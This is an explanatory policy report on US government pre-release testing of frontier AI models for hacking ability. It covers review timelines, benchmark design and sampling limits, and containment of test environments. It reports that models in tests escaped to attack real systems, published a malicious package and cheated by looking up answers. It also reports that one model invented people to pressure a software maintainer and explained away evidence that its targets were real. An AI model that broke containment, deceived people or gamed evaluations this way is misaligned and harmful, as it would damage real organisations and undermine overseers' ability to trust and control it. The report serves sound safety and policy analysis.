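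Testers also do better work if they know how a system is built. Anthropic gave them descriptions of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, its internal rules on forbidden requests, and live scores from its filters rating how suspicious each attempt was. With the scores, testers could see at once whether a change had brought an attack closer to success. EO 14409 mentions access to models but no supporting documents. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would make reviews compulsory and require developers to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans.

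### Why testers want fewer safeguards

Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns that it won't write one when asked in that way, but not whether it could. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of its predecessor, but it also refuses more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59% in tests that try to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. An evaluator who saw only the versions with safeguards might wrongly conclude that Astra would be less dangerous than Sol if stolen.

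Testing the unprotected version shows the worst case, in which an attacker defeats the safeguards or steals the model and removes them. It also gives testers a starting point for developing attacks. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and testers developed an attack on the least protected version, then refined it against stronger defences.

These versions need careful handling because anyone who copies the parameter files can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Storing the files on a government network protects against some thieves but creates another target, and access logs help investigators find a dishonest employee only after the files are copied. Test records are also sensitive because they can describe unpatched vulnerabilities. During one evaluation, Astra found and used two that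 were previously unknown, and anyone who obtained the records could have learned how to exploit them before the software's maintainers had a patch.

The model can also cause damage without a thief or a dishonest employee, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind that incident to build a simulation with decoy targets outside the assignment. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Reviewers cannot assume that the next unfamiliar model will behave as well as Astra, so part of their job is to find out whether it does.

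Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it was introducing controls for such work, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, encryption, stronger protection for parameters, and monitors that can interrupt a risky action. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these standards. A federal laboratory would need similar controls. No public text specifies whether the government must delete its copy of a model when the review ends, or who is responsible if the copy leaks.

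### Who runs the tests, and what they have found

EO 14409 assigns the benchmarking process to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA without specifying which staff will run the tests. Sources told Axios in August that officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. A source also told Axios that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026). OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions.

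CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report. The head of NIST has been filling in. Staff have also left, which is a particular problem because CAISI's testers get better as they learn how each developer's systems work.

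The clearest accounts of CAISI's findings date from 2025 and concern safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI tested the filters Anthropic uses to block misuse of its Claude models and found several ways around them, including attacks that worked on many kinds of forbidden requests. After one finding, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards because a narrow patch would have left related weaknesses open. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak attack into an effective one.

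In July 2025, CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates software for its user. CAISI had already been testing the cyber and chemical-biological abilities of OpenAI's models for more than a year. It found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop, citing OpenAI, reported that a sophisticated attacker could have used them to bypass the company's protections and take remote control of computer systems.

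These results show that government testers can find problems that capable companies have missed, but not how often, because the companies decided what to publish. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that both companies improved their security because of the tests but adds few details. CAISI's findings on GPT-5.6 are not public.

### What the developer is told

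CAISI's agreements support information sharing so that companies can voluntarily improve their products. Anthropic, for example, spoke to the testers every day during critical phases, and its engineers began strengthening the safeguards while testing continued.

The EO 14409 channel may be less open. The order directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to disclose. If the details of a test are classified, a developer can discuss them only through employees with security clearances, who may be unable to tell uncleared colleagues why a change is needed. The order does not require a written explanation or provide an appeal. De Mooy proposes both, with secret details removed, and wants every review to end in one of five outcomes, ranging from "proceed" to a restriction under a named law. Even without an appeal,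 a short unclassified statement of what to fix would be valuable, because the people writing the fix need to know its purpose.

### How trusted partners get early access

A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a covered model before the general public. The order lets the government and the developer choose partners together to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. It separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order sets no criteria for choosing partners, and Axios' sources could not say who would qualify under the August framework.

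GPT-5.6 had about 20 partners at first. OpenAI told the public that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The memo describes something close to a veto, and it is probably the better guide to the government's role, since Altman was explaining to his own staff why customers had to wait. Some partners could use the model through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for using AI models over the internet, without holding its parameters.

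By early August, De Mooy had counted roughly 100 organisations with approved early access and found no published rules for joining them. Who gets access matters commercially, because the newest model gives a bank or security company an advantage over competitors without it, and it also affects how much good early access does. A rural hospital may urgently need protection but have nobody who can interpret a list of software flaws, while the company that writes the hospital's software can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. If the aim is to get patches out before attackers have the model, software makers should usually come first. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs, which would at least make officials state that kind of reasoning.

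Secret selection is also open to favouritism. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which one political party gets the newest models before an election and the other does not. There is no evidence that this has happened. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be partners. Britain's institute received Mythos under Anthropic's own programme, but when Conner wrote in October, it was still uncertain whether the framework allowed such sharing.

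### What happens at release

The review does not end with an approval step, and the order says it must not be read as authorising a compulsory licence. When Axios' source said that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI did not need a permit, but it held back a finished product at the government's request until after further testing and meetings.

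Lutnick met Altman on 24 June, and OpenAI opened the restricted preview two days later. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government supported a broad launch "very soon" if the additional testing raised no concerns. OpenAI announced the launch late on 7 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened.

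Astra was OpenAI's first major release after officials completed the August framework. OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra. On 3 September, it offered the model to selected organisations and told paying customers to expect it within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It is not public whether the government had Astra for 30 days beforehand.

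A release of this kind happens in stages, and the public may never get the version that worried the reviewers. It also makes testing after release more important, since people will keep looking for ways around the safeguards. CAISI's agreements cover such testing, but EO 14409 does not provide for it.

### What fits into 30 days

The order allows up to 30 days of government access before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets it the same way. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer used all 30 days and then ran a preview as long as GPT-5.6's, the public would wait 43 days.

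Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days. No official timetable is public, but a review that used the whole period might look like this:

- Days 1 to 3: Staff install the model or connect to it, check that it performs as well as it does for the developer, and test the controls that isolate it.
- Days 4 to 10: Computers run the model through sets of hacking problems day and night, while staff investigate surprising results.
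- Days 8 to 21: Specialists work with the model against a few well-defended targets, such as a browser or an operating system.
- Days 11 to 24: Other testers attack the version with safeguards, the developer repairs what it can, and the testers try again.
- Days 25 to 30: The agencies write their assessment, brief the developer and settle the list of partners.

The 30-day example is tight but realistic. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos within six days of the model's announcement, and CAISI's extra testing of GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks. The schedule is tighter for safeguards. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards before it launched GPT-5.6, and Anthropic concluded from a year of work with the two governments that long collaborations uncover more complex weaknesses than single evaluations. Testers can discover within a month that a safeguard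 needs redesigning, but that is rarely enough time to redesign it and test the replacement.

The schedule also leaves almost no time to repair other people's software. Most flaws that the model finds in browsers or operating systems on day 20 will still be unpatched on day 30. The partner stage exists partly for this reason, so the order's failure to specify how long that stage lasts is a serious omission.

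### When the model changes during the review

Suppose the developer changes its model on day 24. How much of the assessment survives depends on what it changed.

If the developer trained the model further, even briefly, the capability results may be out of date. De Mooy warns that fine-tuning (brief extra training on selected examples) can change what a model can do with very little computing power. In the remaining six days, the agencies could repeat the automated tests, but not two weeks of specialist work.

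If the developer changed only the filters around the model, the results from the unprotected version are still valid because its parameters are the same, but the safeguard results are not. A filter that blocks one newly discovered trick may let an older one through, so testers have to repeat attacks that earlier versions had stopped. Before Astra's release, OpenAI checked that tricks from previous rounds of testing still failed.

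The developer might also leave the parameters and filters unchanged but have the model use more computation per task. GPT-5.6, for example, was due to get an "ultra" mode that divides a task among several copies of the model. Together, the copies may complete an attack that one copy could not, so a review of the single model could underestimate the product's capabilities.

The published order does not address any of these cases. It does not specify whether a change restarts the 30 days, and it does not require a developer to confirm that it is releasing the version the agencies tested. Gottheimer's bill would require a new review before a developer deployed a model with "substantial modifications", but someone would still have to define the term. A sensible rule would match the repeat tests to the change: capability tests after more training, safeguard tests after new filters, and tests of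 the whole product after adding tools or extra copies. Otherwise developers would restart the 30 days for every small correction or release models that nobody in government had tested in their final form.

### What the delay costs

A 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of the 49-day median gap between a leading developer's frontier models. The 43 days in the example above would end six days before the next model was due.

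A review need not reduce the number of models developers release, because a company can train its next model while officials test the last one. If every model waits 30 days, customers still get a new one every 49 days, but each arrives a month later. The company loses a month of sales at first, and it loses more if a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime. A 49-day lead over a rival would shrink to 19 days. The delay may be shorter than the review, because a developer can run its own final tests at the same time. But officials prefer to test versions close to release, which reduces that overlap.

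How a delay affects security depends on what attackers already have. If they have no comparable model, a delay keeps the new one from them and gives the government time to learn about the threat. Once a rival company or an open-weight developer has released something similar, a delay mainly holds back defenders. A fixed number of days cannot suit both situations, so reviewers should consider which similar models are already available.

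OpenAI accepted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 but did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. Altman called it "not our preferred long term model". They objected more to officials controlling access to a finished product than to the number of days involved. RANE warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the administration was heading for something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Not all smaller companies share these objections. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that the pace of new releases was exactly why voluntary reviews were necessary.

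De Mooy criticizes the limit as vague. She thinks the GPT-5.6 case showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She would set a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Gottheimer's bill would similarly give the NSA 30 days, with the option to add 30 more, and let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

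A firm end date would press the agencies to finish and let developers plan their launches. But if there were too few testers, a dangerous model could reach the public without a complete review. The extension in Gottheimer's bill partly addresses that problem, but it could mean a 60-day wait, which is longer than the median gap between models.

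## How are a model's hacking abilities measured, and what can a test miss?

The classified benchmark for EO 14409 probably resembles the tests that CAISI and UK AISI already run and partly publish. This is an inference, based mainly on Semafor's report about the August framework. The agencies also had only two months to set up the benchmark, which left little time to invent and check a wholly new method. The NSA could have added secret targets or techniques of its own, though.

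Public tests include capture-the-flag exercises, attacks on flaws in real software, simulated company networks, and trials that measure how much a model helps a person. Except in the trials with people, the model works alone as an agent. Software called a scaffold or harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and lets the model try again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Testers set the budget in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 100 million tokens is roughly 75 million words, though much of that is the model rereading its own earlier work.

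### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a short piece of secret text, the flag, on a computer, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is simple because a program can check the model's answer against the flag. UK AISI reported in 2026 that Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. The institute averaged the results of five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

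To compare models over time, the institute converts such results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model that had a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin.

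These figures are less exact than they look because the institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't show how much further its abilities go. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford University's annual AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years are "saturated in months".

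Models can also score well by looking up answers, which doesn't show that they can hack. CAISI examined records of models attempting Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a published solution online. A secret benchmark avoids this problem because its answers are not on the web or in training data. This is a good reason to keep the federal questions secret, but not to hide which kinds of ability they test.

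### Flaws in real software

Designers plant the flaws in capture-the-flag exercises, whereas real programs contain accidental ones. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told what the flaw is and tries to turn it into a working exploit. It earns credit for each milestone, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to making the browser run code of the attacker's choice. This partial credit distinguishes a model that nearly succeeds from one that makes no progress.

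CAISI (2026) published ExploitBench results from its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but reached the final milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to reduce refusals. The published summary doesn't give the number of attempts per flaw or the token budget for this test, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the testers probed the models' abilities.

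ExploitBench does not measure how well a model finds new flaws, which is harder to score because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. Testers can count the flaws a model finds and programmers confirm, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but they can't count the ones it misses. They can also test whether the model can find flaws that programmers have already fixed, as long as the fixes were not in its training data.

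CAISI uses a method based on item response theory to combine results from different benchmarks. Examiners use the same theory to compare pupils who took different exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance (odds of ten to one). Kimi K3's rating was less certain than the others because it was based only on ExploitBench.

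### Simulated company networks

In most real attacks, the attacker must complete a long series of steps. Testers imitate this with a cyber range, a private network of computers whose flaws let an attacker move from one machine to the next. UK AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and testers record how many steps it completes and whether it reaches the end.

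In results that UK AISI published in May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack on The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. In July, CAISI reported that the best result on The Last Ones was seven completions in ten attempts. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

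The choice of test affects how advanced a model seems. On UK AISI's short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February 2026, but on the ranges it was closer to one from November 2025. A federal threshold based on short tasks could therefore cover a model that one based on long attacks would leave out.

### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers give the same hacking task to two groups of similar people, let one group use the model, and compare how many succeed or how long they take. If 5 of 50 novices succeed with internet searches and 20 of another 50 succeed with the model, the uplift is 30 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 46.

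Neither CAISI nor UK AISI seems to have published a 2026 result for a hacking trial of this kind. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the nearest published work, DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Because the models answer the questions themselves, DualChem shows how good their advice might be, but not whether a novice could act on it.

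Trials with people are slow and expensive, so they would be hard to complete within a 30-day review. They are most informative about models that cannot finish an attack alone. If a model can carry out all 32 steps of a network attack, its user may contribute little more than the choice of target. Trials could still measure how much a model helps defenders. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers to weigh that help alongside the risks.

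### Why results are often lower bounds

A success shows that a model can do the task under the conditions of the test, but a failure may mean only that the testers did not draw out its full ability. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do by giving it tools, instructions, computing time and repeated attempts. This effort is called elicitation, and testers often limit it to save money or to keep their results comparable.

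UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. On the ranges, the institute expects scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. The institute also uses a simple scaffold, and a better one would raise the scores further. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens and a better scaffold than the testers did.

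The model may also improve after the test. The version of Mythos Preview that finished both ranges was a newer checkpoint (a copy saved later in training) than the one UK AISI had assessed before the model's announcement. Even when the parameters stay the same, outsiders may build better scaffolds after release, so a federal assessment from June could understate the model's abilities by December. This is another reason to repeat the tests after release.

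A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, or do badly on purpose, and researchers could not tell why from the score alone. They try to prevent this by making tests look like ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose records no tested model could reliably distinguish from records of real use, but it still lists awareness of testing among the study's limitations. That study examined whether models behave as intended, not how well they hack. Hacking tests are harder to disguise, because a request to break into a network and fetch a flag looks like an exercise to anyone who knows the field.

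### What ten failures can rule out

Most published scores for long attacks are based on ten attempts. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. The same calculation gives the limits for longer runs of failure.

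| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest true success rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attacker may try far more often than the testers did. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 90% chance of failing all of ten attempts and a 37% chance of failing all of a hundred, but an attacker who used it 1,000 times could expect about ten successes. A model with a success rate of 0.1% would usually fail every attempt in a test of 100, yet an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries and a 99% chance in 5,000.

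The testers' limit of ten attempts is most misleading when an attacker can make many more at little expense or risk. Someone developing a browser exploit can fail thousands of times on a private copy without anyone noticing. Someone attacking one bank's network cannot, because failures set off alarms. But an attacker who will accept any weak victim could try the same method once against each of several thousand companies.

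Small samples also make it hard to rank models or apply a threshold. Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts and GPT-5.5's three in ten could easily come from equally capable models. Suppose the NSA selected models for review if they finished a range in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would miss that threshold by chance in 38% of tests, and its developer would avoid the review.

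More attempts would fix this. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, or 300 billion tokens at 100 million each. Assuming a round $1 per million tokens, testing one model on one range would cost $300,000, or 3% of CAISI's annual funding. If each attempt lasted 20 hours, about 360 would have to run at once to finish within a week. The NSA could probably afford this for a few important tests. Running a few tests thousands of times makes more sense than adding many new kinds of test and running each ten times, at least for models close to the threshold.

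### Why a high score can overstate the danger

The ranges also make some things easier than they would be in practice. CAISI lists the main differences for The Last Ones: nobody is defending the network, there is no security software, the model is not penalized for actions that would trigger alerts, and the designers have made sure that a path to the goal exists. The model also starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

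These differences can change the result a great deal. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the attacker at each of the 32 steps, the attacker would get through all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time. A model that finishes the undefended range in 60% of attempts would then finish the defended one in about 12%. The 5% is invented, and real defenders' chances would vary from step to step, but the example shows why a 60% score on an undefended range does not mean a 60% chance of taking over a well-run company. UK AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges, and the NSA's specialists could do the same for a federal test.

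However, many companies are not well run. CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's single success that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Unplanned evidence about real networks came in the summer of 2026, when models taking hacking tests attacked several of them.

### When tests reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed limited internal datasets and service credentials (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in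 test*). Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, and the models touched four accounts on outside services, according to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

In its technical report, OpenAI lists stronger monitoring and alerts, closer checks on models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central process for responding to incidents. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). The incident also matters for scoring, because a model that steals the answers can get full marks without solving the problems. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of a run before they trust its score.

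Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, all in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

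In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and other targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

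That last model found one victim after looking at about 9,000 possible targets, which shows the attacker's arithmetic from the sampling example in practice. Both it and Opus 4.7 got in through basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords, that competent defenders are supposed to remove. Scores from undefended ranges may exaggerate the danger to a major bank, but they are a better guide to the danger to organisations that leave such weaknesses open.

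In August, Anthropic came across records that its first review had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January intrusion had gone unreported for about seven months, even though Anthropic was already monitoring some of its tests.

The company also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a behavioural one, since the models had been wrongly told that everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had taken reckless risks to finish their tasks. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only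 when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The UK AISI incident differed because the testers had deliberately given the models internet access, as a human attacker would have. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge across seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

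The institute found no real-world harm from the activity, which began on 25 July. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the model to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the exercise. The instruction does not fully explain the behavior, because models also went outside the exercise in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

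Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in simulated replays that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its victims were simulated. It frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's separate replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs started from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 treated real life as a test and behaved worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model says it knows the situation isn't real.

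Other developers had similar problems. Meta said that an outside tester's error let its Muse Spark 1.1 model exploit a real website and alter its database. OpenAI disclosed another incident, separate from the Hugging Face one, in a test run with Irregular. According to the SC Media commentary, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single fault in one exercise. Several developers had relied on the same tester, so its mistake affected all of them.

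### What a federal testing site would need

A federal site would face the same risks with even newer models. It should keep test machines off the internet by default and check the isolation before every evaluation instead of trusting the settings. These are among the rules that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Under these rules, testers must also have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision, and must confirm that every challenge has a solution. Their instructions to the model must state which systems it may attack, and must be worded as orders. "You should not access the internet" is better than "you do not have internet access", which becomes false and may mislead the model if the connection turns out to be open.

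The Australian government's November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. Live monitoring should be able to stop a run without waiting for a person. It should also track what the model does on the network, because a model's own reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the summer's incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. The company's new live monitors caught the case.

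Complete records are as important as good barriers. The SC Media commentary says testers should be able to determine, months later, whether a given run used a faulty configuration. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it had kept the records. At a federal site, complete records would also let an independent team check whether a high score came from solving the task or from finding the answer.

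Testing on a classified network would solve part of the problem, since such networks are separate from the public internet. Testers could copy the software libraries and manuals a model needs onto it to preserve some realism. But a model that got out of its test environment there could reach far more sensitive systems than Hugging Face's, so the test network should also be separate from the government's other classified networks.

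Secrecy would make it harder to notify a company harmed by a test. UK AISI told the code-hosting company GitHub what had happened, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and published an account within about a week. If a model escaped from a classified test and damaged a private company's systems, officials would have to decide how much they could tell the company. They should decide this before testing starts, because a company that does not know about an intrusion won't know to change its stolen passwords.

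The site would also need spare capacity. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its incident and was not ready to resume most evaluation work until the start of October. The interruption lasted about nine weeks, twice as long as a full federal review. If the United States had only one testing site and it closed for that long, officials would have to let developers release new models without a complete assessment or ask them to wait. A second site, built and configured by a different team, would keep reviews going and be less likely to share the first one's faults.

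## What do the encryption weaknesses found in late 2026 show about early government access?

The encryption disclosures of late 2026 are the clearest public case of officials learning about a dangerous AI discovery before almost everyone else. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and their companies told the government. The public record does not show that a federal review or research team found any of the weaknesses. Officials used the early notice to prepare some useful guidance, but their public warning confused even specialists.

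### What post-quantum encryption is

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common methods, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy and recovering them from the product is hard. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, and a patient person can work backwards. But a typical RSA key has more than 600 digits, and no published method can factor a number that long in a useful time on today's computers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many websites and Bitcoin, relies on a different problem of the same kind. Both methods also produce digital signatures, which let a device check that a software update came from its maker.

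A large enough quantum computer, which would exploit the physics of very small particles, could undo both calculations. Researchers have known this since the 1990s, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, an Associated Press report, but nobody has built a machine that big. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary phones and servers but uses different mathematical problems, which experts believe would be hard even for quantum computers. NIST published the first standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are repeating grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on squared paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions.

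The agencies want organisations to switch before large quantum computers exist because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. If a medical record must stay private for 20 years but its encryption fails after ten, anyone who copies it today will be able to read it for the last ten. Digital signatures can't be forged retroactively in this way, but some equipment has its signature checks built into the hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that such checks may be impossible to update after purchase.

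AI gives organisations another reason to switch, because a model might find a way to break the older mathematics without a quantum computer. The new standards rely on different mathematics, so the same upgrade can protect against both threats.

### Summer to November: reports in private

According to VandeHei, the private conversations began in the summer. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

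The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small, dedicated team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The account comes from unnamed sources cited by the New York Times, as relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Such a team would be close to a government-priority research team, except that its staff would presumably be company employees. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed the request when the Times published its report on 3 December.

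Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and Google's had almost stopped in November, according to Reuters' sources (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). If Anthropic stopped because the NSA asked it to, the government knew enough to be worried at least a month before it warned the public.

### 30 November: the lattice papers

Anthropic published separate results on 30 November, and much of the later confusion came from mixing these up with the secret findings. An unreleased version of Claude had found a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

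Three independent researchers who reviewed the work told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). It would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) qubits, the basic units of such a machine, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, an Economist article published by the Hindustan Times, reports that the attack would also be far slower than ones cryptographers already knew, so the practical strength of the standards has not changed.

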